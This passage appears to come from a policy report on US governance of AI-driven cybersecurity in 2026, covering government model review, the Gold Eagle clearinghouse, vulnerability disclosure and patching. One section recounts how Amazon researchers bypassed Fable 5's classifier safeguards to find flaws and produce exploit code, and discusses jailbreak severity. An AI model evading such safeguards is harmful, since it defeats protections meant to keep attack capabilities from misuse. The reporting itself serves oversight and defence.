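OpenAI and others in industry wanted a civilian agency to evaluate models and pressed for CAISI to have a central role, according to Horizon. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill to put oversight under civilian control, told reporters that AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned".

The case for having the NSA test models is that it has some of the government's most skilled hackers and knows which techniques foreign states use. A good test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks might include flaws or methods that the government cannot reveal. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model for it.

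Because the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and nobody outside government can comment on the criteria, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes. The firm adds that foreign developers may have trouble at home if they submit their models to an American signals intelligence agency. The agency may also have its own interest in the models, since it collects intelligence from foreign computer systems. The order requires the framework to limit how the government uses a model during the review, but outsiders cannot check whether those limits rule out intelligence operations.

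The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the government, and several already work for the agencies whose judgements they would be checking. They would therefore find it easier to resist a developer than to contradict the NSA.

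A civilian agency could run the cyber tests if the NSA supplied the secret tasks, so the NSA's classified knowledge is not by itself enough reason to give it the job. CAISI and the national laboratories already use classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The better argument for the NSA is that moving its expertise to another agency would take time. That is a reason to let it run the benchmark for now, but not to withhold the procedure, the grounds for appeal or the rules on what officials may do with a model.

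### Project Glasswing and Fable 5

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners including Amazon, Google and Microsoft for defensive security work. Anthropic chose the partners itself, and the project needed no federal procedure. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) gives the example of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

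Companies benefit from such claims about their own products, so outside checks matter. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model showed a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This supports some restriction on the model, because attackers need exploits. It is less clear how much the partners gained over defenders who searched for flaws with models already on sale.

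On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Anthropic decides who may use Mythos 5, and gave it to a small number of Glasswing partners. Almost anyone can buy access to Fable 5, which has the same underlying model but stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what Fable 5's users ask for and what the model produces. If a classifier blocks a request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, handles it instead.

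Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set Fable 5's to block many requests that are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. Fable 5 may therefore not help a programmer with a security bug, but someone who gets past the classifiers will often reach only the harmless requests in the margin. A universal jailbreak, which opens up a wide range of harmful tasks, would be far more serious. Testers had not found one by the end of June, though Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will.

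The partners can keep their advantage after general release because their version has fewer restrictions. That advantage lasts as long as Fable 5's safeguards hold and no rival sells an equally capable model without such safeguards.

### The export controls of June 2026

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

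A report by Amazon researchers prompted the US government's directive. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, described the flaws as minor and already known. Its later account added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

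If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can easily check its claim. The episode also showed that there was no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability, but a government that had seen only the demonstration could not have known this on 12 June.

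Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

The government never published its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that certain exports need a licence. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one to deny a product to every foreigner in the world.

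Officials reportedly saw the controls as the quickest way to limit misuse while Anthropic fixed the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said he hoped the company would fix it and the model would return to general release.

The government can therefore force a commercial model off the market within hours. The no-licensing clause did not prevent this, because the power probably came from a different law. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's role in terms that fit a licensing authority. He wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported.

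Anthropic worked with American officials on Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch, but its cooperation did not protect it. Its case is therefore not evidence that the government punishes developers who refuse to take part in testing. It gives other developers a further reason to be careful about what they volunteer, though officials may be slower to panic over a flaw in a model they know well.

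On 30 June, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to models and safeguards, help from its staff with tests, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It described these promises as an extension of nearly two years of joint work, but it made them on the day the controls ended, and the pressure very likely played a part. The company also wants Congress to give the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

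The threat is real but crude. It became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, so American criminals would still have had access. Commerce also did not explain why it singled out Anthropic, which led some observers to suspect a connection with the Department of War's decision earlier in the year to label the company a supply chain risk.

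### How much time a head start gives

Early access helps only if defenders can find flaws, repair them and install the repairs before attackers get a comparable model. Thirty days is a short time for this. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a software maker 90 days to produce a patch before it publishes the details. Users then have to install it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers were already exploiting.

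Suppose partners find a flaw on their first day with the model, the software's maker takes the full 90 days to fix it, and users then take 55 days to protect half of the affected systems. That takes 145 days. If the government also reviews the model for 30 days before partners get it, attackers must be at least 175 days behind for even half of the systems to be protected in time. This estimate is cautious, because many makers work faster and AI may speed up the rest, but the other half of the systems would still be unprotected.

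Epoch AI's estimate gives a rough idea of the attackers' delay. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, other leading developers might have matched it by about November. That lag of about 210 days would leave the partners 35 days to spare. If the lag were four months, they would be 55 days short, and skipping the government's review would recover only 30 of those days.

The time until open-weight models catch up matters most, because their users can remove safeguards and no company can cut off a criminal who has downloaded the weights. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. Kimi K2.7's success with the Amazon tests shows that restricting one company's product achieves little when anyone can already download a model with the same ability. It does not show that Kimi K2.7 had caught up with Mythos, since much weaker models could also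 do those tasks.

These figures support early access for defenders more than they support the 30-day review. Until software makers also have the model, nobody outside government can use it to fix software, and developers who ignore the framework continue their work. The review is worth the delay if it finds a dangerous weakness in the model or its safeguards, or if officials use the month to choose partners well. To lose less time, the government could give the most important software makers access on the same day as its own testers. The order also allows developers to offer less than the full 30 days.

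### Small operators and smaller developers

A rural hospital or small-town water company is unlikely to be among the first trusted partners. Another section of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", but it provides no new money for this. Kertai and Castro proposed a one-time federal programme of $500 million in matching credits for using frontier models to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems.

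Small operators may need other help more than direct access to the models. A water company does not write the software that runs its pumps and usually cannot correct it. If the software's maker is a trusted partner, the company benefits through patches, provided its staff have time to install them. It makes sense to give scarce early access to those who maintain software that many small operators use, and to spend public money on helping operators install patches. This would not fix weaknesses in an operator's own set-up, such as an unchanged password or a control system connected to the internet by mistake, but ordinary security help would fix most of those without a frontier model.

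Outsiders cannot judge whether the partners are the organisations best placed to help others, because the selection criteria are secret. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does. A small company that maintains an important software library could then make its case for early access when competing with a large bank.

On 9 September more than 25 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the framework. They argued in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026) that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the White House had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions.

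The scheme also puts burdens on large firms that smaller ones avoid, because only developers of state-of-the-art closed models have to consider handing them over for review and waiting. Open-weight developers face no review, and Nolan reports that some observers think this could help firms that are trying to catch up. Some open-weight developers instead fear they will lose out because customers such as banks and government departments will come to prefer models that officials have examined. Ropes & Gray likewise warns that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the expected standard.

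There is no evidence yet that customers are choosing models on this basis, and they could hardly do so while the reviews are secret. Large firms already have an advantage because they know what officials will ask for and can plan their releases around it, while a smaller developer close to the threshold has to guess. Publishing the framework would remove most of that advantage, and the benchmark could stay classified. The coalition accepted that the government may have good reasons to withhold some parts.

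## Reporting and patching software flaws found by AI

Software makers, security researchers and governments worked out most of the steps from finding a flaw to installing a patch when people found flaws one at a time. AI models now find them by the thousand, and Gold Eagle is the American government's attempt to help the existing process handle that volume.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

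Suppose a bank's security team asks a model to search the open-source code in the software the bank buys. The model finds the missing length check in the log library from the earlier example.

An engineer at the bank has to find out whether the flaw is real, because models sometimes flag code that no outsider can reach, or overlook a check elsewhere in the program. The engineer makes a log file with a false length, feeds it to the library on an isolated computer and sees the program write past the end of its memory. The engineer then searches public records and finds no earlier report of the flaw.

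The bank then writes privately to the volunteer who maintains the library. A useful report lists the affected versions, includes the test file and a suggested fix, and gives the date the bank plans to publish. If the volunteer does not answer, or if dozens of companies use the library and all need a warning, the bank can ask a coordinator for help. The main American coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It runs the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where the finder, the maintainer and the affected companies can discuss a case in private. CISA funds VINCE, and finders may use it anonymously. CERT/CC turns down some cases, depending on how serious they are and whether it can help. In any case, it advises finders to try contacting the software's maker themselves.

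An organisation authorised to number flaws reserves an identifier, such as CVE-2026-12345, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. The identifier can exist for weeks before any details are published.

The volunteer adds the missing check, the bank confirms that its test file no longer triggers the flaw, and the software company builds the corrected library into its monitoring product. With open-source software, anyone can read a change once it is public, and an attacker who sees a new length check can guess what the flaw was. Maintainers of important projects therefore often prepare the correction in a private copy of the code and release it together with the warning.

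On the agreed day the volunteer publishes the new version and an advisory. Both the data-centre operator and attackers can now learn that the operator's servers are exposed. Attackers can use AI to write exploits for newly discovered flaws within minutes, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. The operator may need weeks to find the affected servers, test the new version on a few of them and then install it on the rest.

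CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes a similar sequence, with time for users to protect themselves before publication. Giving users that time is practical for the maker of a pump controller, which knows its customers, but nearly impossible for a free library that anyone can download. When a maker does not respond or will not set a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after its first attempt at contact, even if no patch exists. Publishing without a patch endangers users, but the threat of it is the main way to pressure a slow company.

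### The CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database

The identifier comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that the non-profit MITRE has maintained since 1999 with federal money. Several hundred software companies, coordinators and other bodies can assign identifiers, each for its own area. The list gained about 40,000 entries in 2024 and about 48,000 in 2025.

A CVE record can be very brief. The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, adds a severity score from 0 to 10, the type of programming mistake and standardised names for the affected products. A firm's scanning software compares these names with a list of what the firm has installed, so if they are missing, the scanner may not warn the firm about a flaw in an installed product.

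In February 2024 NIST fell behind with this work, and thousands of records went without the extra details. Later that year NIST said it had dealt with every flaw in the backlog that attackers were known to be using. It admitted that it had been too optimistic about clearing the rest, partly because outside organisations were supplying data in a format that its systems could not import efficiently. In August 2026 it asked the public how to modernise the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to the whole CVE system.

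In April 2025, CISA extended MITRE's contract to run the CVE list only at the last moment. At the 2026 RSAC conference, a panel of security leaders from technology companies called the list "weirdly fragile" (American Banker, *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'*, 2026). Congress has since looked at a proposal to formalise the programme. Officials warned that rigid rules could keep it from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

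Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's vulnerability response branch, told the Black Hat security conference in August that CVE "will find a way to scale", Cybersecurity Dive reported. By late October Cerkovnik was about to leave the agency, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*. CISA published a plan to improve CVE records in September. Experts complained that the plan did not address software identifiers and that CISA had not released baseline figures, according to Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*. Without a baseline, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the records improve.

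CISA has stated in a directive that CVE is not a complete list and that agencies should also fix flaws missing from it, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). AI could easily increase the number of missing flaws. A volunteer who fixes 200 flaws in a month may not request a CVE number for each one, and a company that relies on CVE to decide what to update would then miss some of the fixes.

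### Does listing an exploited flaw speed its repair?

Since 2021 CISA has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. It had nearly 1,500 entries at the end of 2025, compared with some 300,000 in CVE. Civilian federal agencies must fix the listed flaws by a deadline, and many companies use the catalogue as a guide.

Bitsight, a company that scans organisations' systems from the internet, reported in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that the median time to fix a listed flaw was 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. The difference probably exaggerates the effect of listing. Flaws that attackers are exploiting make the news, and software makers press their customers to update, so many organisations would have fixed these flaws sooner anyway. Bitsight also found that federal agencies, which have to meet the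 deadlines for fixing listed flaws, met them more often than other organisations did. This comparison is more telling, and it suggests that enforcing deadlines helps.

The catalogue has not solved the wider problem. According to the security company Tenable, Verizon's 2026 breach report found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than in 2024, when they fixed 38 per cent. The catalogue is also of little use for flaws that a model has just found, because it lists a flaw only after attackers have exploited it.

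### How Gold Eagle handles a report

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It said Gold Eagle would use the government's existing authorities and resources, so the clearinghouse has no new legal powers and companies join voluntarily.

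Under the Federal Register text, the clearinghouse is supposed to find and confirm flaws, coordinate their repair and the distribution of patches, and stop participants from scanning the same software twice. It should help most where many firms use similar models to scan the same popular libraries. Without it, a volunteer who maintains a library might get differently worded reports of one flaw from ten banks and have to work out that they all describe the same problem.

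Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and merges the duplicates. Automated tools, some using AI, help analyse the reports and rank them for CERT/CC, a spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov, and should then go to the software's maker in the usual way.

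According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, officials also described a team of government and industry engineers who sort the flaws and help fix them. At the launch, officials were still building a way to send details to the people who need them without leaks. They intend to search for flaws as well as receive reports of them, using commercial models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

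Gold Eagle leaves much of the reporting system unchanged. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* points out that anyone who finds a flaw by traditional means should keep reporting it directly through VINCE, and that a company under attack should use the existing incident channels.

Much of the programme's design is still unknown. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists details missing from the announcement, including who takes part, how the programme chooses software to test and how long its findings stay within the group. The firm could not tell whether software makers may warn customers outside the programme, or whether anyone must write or install a patch. Anthropic has said it will participate, but the administration had not named any companies when Cybersecurity Dive covered the launch.

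Officials do not appear to have published any results from the Gold Eagle clearinghouse since July. The White House said at the launch that it had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no count of reports, confirmed flaws or patches. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the federal immigration service, said participation could be one of the clearinghouse's biggest challenges in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Companies that join rely on the liability protection of the 2015 information-sharing act, which Congress keeps renewing for short periods.

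### More flaws than maintainers can fix

This example uses invented numbers to show where a backlog forms. Suppose the maintainers of a group of open-source projects have 2,000 hours a week between them. They receive 1,000 reports a week, of which 60 per cent are duplicates or false. Checking a report takes one hour, and repairing a flaw takes eight.

| Illustrative case | Reports reaching maintainers each week | Share that are duplicates or false | Real flaws each week | Patches each week | Growth of backlog each week |
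|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clearinghouse | 1,000 | 60% | 400 | 125 | 275 |
| A clearinghouse removes duplicates and false reports | 400 | 0% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| It also supplies draft patches that halve repair time | 400 | 0% | 400 | 400 | 0 |

With no clearinghouse, maintainers have 14,300 unrepaired flaws after a year. A perfect filter still leaves 10,400. The backlog stops growing only when maintainers get help with repairs, and if better models then double the number of real flaws found to 800 a week, it starts growing again, by 500 a week.

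Sorting flaws by severity still matters a great deal. If one real flaw in ten is serious, maintainers face 40 serious flaws a week, and even the 125 patches in the first case are enough to fix them all. The total backlog can therefore grow while the danger falls, as long as someone reliably identifies the serious flaws.

Project Glasswing provides the best public figures for comparison. According to Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202 (28 per cent). They confirmed 1,587 (about nine in ten) as real and 1,094 as high or critical.

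Repairs were further behind. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, looked at Anthropic's public dashboard and counted 97 patches for nearly 1,600 valid flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 6 per cent. She also wrote that the dashboard had shown 27 repaired flaws since 22 May, which seems inconsistent with 97. Either figure may be too low if Anthropic had stopped updating the page, and some of the reports were probably only weeks old. But even a count several times higher would leave most of the flaws unpatched.

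The load falls heavily on volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its cash rewards for bug reports in January 2026, after fewer than one in 20 reports the previous year identified a real vulnerability. False reports may now be a smaller part of the problem. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the worry about validation was "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. More accurate reports help volunteers but can also give them more work, since a true report takes longer to deal with than a false one.

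Gold Eagle could reduce this workload by checking reports first and passing on fixes that users have already written. Moussouris thinks such a service would have real value "if it is executed well". A White House official promised open-source maintainers the administration's full support, but the executive order gives them no money. Its one clause on grants has officials look for existing funds for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, which would add to the reports maintainers have to handle. Moussouris would rather have governments pay maintainers and require companies that sell closed software to spend part of their profits on the open-source libraries inside it. A cheaper first step would be to expect anyone who submits a flaw found by AI to attach a tested fix. Maintainers would still have to review the fix, but that is usually quicker than writing one.

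### Which patches come first

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells civilian federal agencies how to decide which flaws to fix first. Agencies consider whether the affected machine can be reached from the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step of an attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. The shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, while low-risk flaws can wait. In some cases agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch was installed, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside (CISA, 2026).

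If attackers began to exploit the log library automatically and could take full control of a machine, a public-facing server that used the library would go near the top of the list for patching. An archive machine with the same flaw but no internet connection could usually wait.

Moussouris objects that two or three of the four criteria depend on the organisation, so a central clearinghouse cannot set one order of work that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) partly answers this objection. CISA publishes its own assessment of three of the criteria for every CVE number and leaves agencies to assess only the machine's exposure. But the degree of control an attacker gains over a computer does not determine the harm that follows. An attacker may have the same degree of control over a hospital's cafeteria till as over its drug-dispensing system, and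 only the hospital knows which machine is which.

CISA has changed its public advice in the same direction, ending its weekly roundups of new vulnerabilities in September to concentrate on helping companies set priorities (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). The directive does not bind private companies, but some regulators are pressing them to act faster. New York's financial regulator has told the firms it supervises to review whether they need to find and fix flaws more quickly.

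### Hurried patches and temporary shields

Patches sometimes break working software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Companies therefore test updates and install them in stages, which is difficult under a three-day deadline.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, but officials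 have not linked any of the others to hurried patching. One confirmed case is too little to show that faster patching caused the cluster of outages, but it shows that even an agency with exceptional technical skill can knock out its own systems by patching in a hurry.

Waiting is also dangerous. In March, the security firm Mandiant found that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Some equipment can never receive a conventional patch, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that weaknesses in essential infrastructure could cause more outages, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*.

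A temporary shield may give people more time to patch a flaw by blocking the behaviour that an attack needs, while leaving the faulty program in place. In November, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool for making such shields. It runs on Linux, the operating system on most servers, and uses a feature called eBPF, which lets small programs run safely inside the core of the system without a restart.

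The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool* (2026) describes how the tool works. An AI agent finds a flaw or reads about a new one, reproduces the attack and writes a small shield against it. The operator can first see what the shield would have blocked and check whether legitimate requests would still get through. Once the operator approves the shield, each server downloads it, checks its digital signature and begins blocking. The operator removes the shield when the real patch arrives. For the log library, a shield might stop the monitoring program from opening any file whose stated length does not match its size.

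In a controlled experiment, a shield written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex blocked an attack called Java4Shell. That is encouraging, but one experiment is little evidence of how often shields will interrupt legitimate work on thousands of different servers. If a company distributes a shield widely before a patch exists, an attacker who obtains a copy may also be able to work out the flaw by studying what the shield blocks. Shields therefore seem safest for flaws that are already public or that attackers are already using.

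### Older programmes and a store of secrets

Private groups were already coordinating work on software flaws when Gold Eagle opened. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, to help open-source projects find and handle flaws. Chainguard launched Athena with partners that include Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees "no need for the government to step in here". He favours restoring the staff and partnerships that CISA has lost, because Congress gave CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities.

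The objection is strong for scanning, because Gold Eagle can coordinate only those who join, and researchers outside it will keep scanning whatever they like. Moussouris thinks the government could more realistically stop its own agencies from duplicating one another's work. The objection is weaker for warnings and priorities, because the government knows which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter, and a private coordinator usually does not. Lorenc, whose company runs one of the rival programmes, does not expect Gold Eagle to be the first place people report a flaw, but sees a use for it when a flaw needs national coordination.

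The Treasury's leadership is harder to defend. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which explains the choice, but researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and already work with CISA. CERT/CC may also be too small. Moussouris says it lacks the money for enough analysts, and without more of them, reports could sit unread for weeks or months.

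Such a delay also increases the danger that unrepaired flaws will be stolen. A database of confirmed, unrepaired flaws in important software is an obvious target for spies and criminals, who could get from one break-in what would otherwise take many. The government's record is not reassuring, since CISA left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. Defenders of the scheme can fairly reply that VINCE already held private reports before Gold Eagle, and that software companies keep similar lists of their own. But a larger database is more valuable to attackers, and in the illustration above, the maintainers' backlog after a year would contain 14,300 flaws that could be used against their users.

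The managers can limit the damage by storing as little as possible. They could pass each report to the software's maker at once, keep only enough to recognise duplicates, and delete the exploit code when they no longer need it. They could also show each participant only the flaws in software it makes or uses. Officials have promised secure distribution but have not explained how it works.

### Could an intelligence agency keep a flaw secret?

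Spies can use an unpatched flaw to break into foreign computers, and criminals can use the same flaw to break into American ones. When the US government learns of a flaw that is not publicly known, it uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which has a charter from 2017, to decide whether to tell the maker. An agency submits the flaw, other agencies say whether they have an interest in it, and a board of intelligence and civilian members weighs the value of using it against the risk to the public. The charter favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

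The risk of keeping flaws secret became plain in 2017. The NSA had used a flaw in Windows for years before a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit, EternalBlue. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many users had not installed it, and the WannaCry attack used the exploit to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The US government's first public figures on its process for deciding whether to disclose flaws show that it disclosed 39 in 2023. It did not report how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot work out what share it disclosed.

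According to CISA, flaws that reach it through coordinated disclosure are exempt from the process, so officials cannot use the process to withhold them. The exemption should also cover a company's report that passes from Gold Eagle into VINCE, but CISA's statement predates Gold Eagle, and a report may spend some time in the clearinghouse before a VINCE case opens. It is even less clear whether the exemption covers flaws that Gold Eagle finds itself, because a flaw that officials discover by running Mythos closely resembles the government discoveries that the process was created to review.

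The same flaw can also come from more than one source. Schlangen (2026, *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*) imagines that an industry partner sends Gold Eagle a flaw in a widely used network device, and that an independent researcher reports the same flaw later that day. Neither the executive order nor CISA's August fact sheet contains rules on who may delay notice to the device's maker. Schlangen wants Congress to require the clearinghouse to record the source of each confirmed flaw and, by default, to tell the maker immediately. An agency that wanted a delay would have to take the case to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

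This proposal is modest and has few drawbacks. An intelligence agency could reply that some flaws are worth keeping secret for a short time, for example to watch a terrorist group or to learn what a foreign hacker has stolen. The proposal allows this but requires the agency to justify it. AI also weakens the general case for secrecy. When only a few experts could find a difficult flaw, the NSA could hope to be the only one that knew about it for years. If a model that many companies can use found the flaw in an afternoon, a foreign intelligence service may well have found it too.

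Even if a rule ensured that a software maker heard of a flaw on the first day, the NSA, which helps to run Gold Eagle, could use the flaw against foreign targets until users installed the patch. The public documents do not address this possibility, and a company that sells software abroad might reasonably want an answer before it joins.

### China's duty to report to the state

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them, usually long before a patch exists. The rules also generally bar researchers from publishing details before the maker has a patch, and from disclosing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

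In December 2021, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j software library. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American organisation that maintains the library, as coordinated disclosure requires.

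*Sleight of Hand*, an Atlantic Council report by Cary and Del Rosso (2023), found that the ministry shares the flaw reports with other bodies, including a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* suggested that the rules might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but it does not prove that any particular attack began with a compulsory report.

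The European Union also requires companies to report flaws, but its requirement is much narrower. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours about flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese state, by contrast, can learn of flaws that no attacker has found.

American companies are still free to report a flaw only to the software's maker. But if the leading AI developers all send their findings to Gold Eagle, the US government could build up a comparable stock of unpatched flaws through voluntary reporting. The main protection against misuse of that stock would then be the rules on who may see a flaw and how soon the software's maker is told, which the administration has not yet published.

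## Handling weaknesses that AI finds in cryptography

The usual process for reporting a software flaw depends on someone being able to write a patch. But an encryption method is a published mathematical procedure that thousands of firms have built into their own products. If the method is weak, a program can follow it perfectly and still be insecure, and no single company can fix the method.

### Why a weak method takes years to replace

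Much of online security relies on public-key cryptography, in which each party has a public key that anyone may see and a private key it keeps secret. Two computers use these keys to agree on a secret code for their messages. A software maker uses its private key to sign an update, so customers' machines can check who sent it. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, are safe only while nobody can work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than an ordinary computer, could work it out. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different mathematical problems, which cryptographers believe even quantum computers could not solve.

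Suppose a bank wants to replace its elliptic curves. A standards body first has to choose a successor, and engineers have to agree how browsers and servers will use it. Programmers then write the new libraries, and the bank's suppliers build them into their products. Both ends of a connection need the new method, so the bank has to support the old one until its customers and partners have changed too. Machines with the old method fixed in a chip need new hardware. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to make such changes without interrupting work or losing security.

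Replacing a weak encryption method does not protect messages that an enemy has already copied. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA believes adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, an organisation is already late if the years its data must stay secret, plus the years it needs to migrate, exceed the years until someone can break the old method. If a hospital must protect records for 25 years, needs five years to migrate and faces a practical attack in 15, a record it sends today will become readable ten years too early, and one it sends just before it finishes migrating will become readable 15 years too early.

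Once a signature scheme is broken, an attacker could forge a software update that every customer's machine would accept. Storing old signatures, unlike storing encrypted data, gains the attacker nothing.

### HAWK

HAWK was a post-quantum signature scheme from an international team that included researchers at Leiden University. NIST was considering it as a future standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

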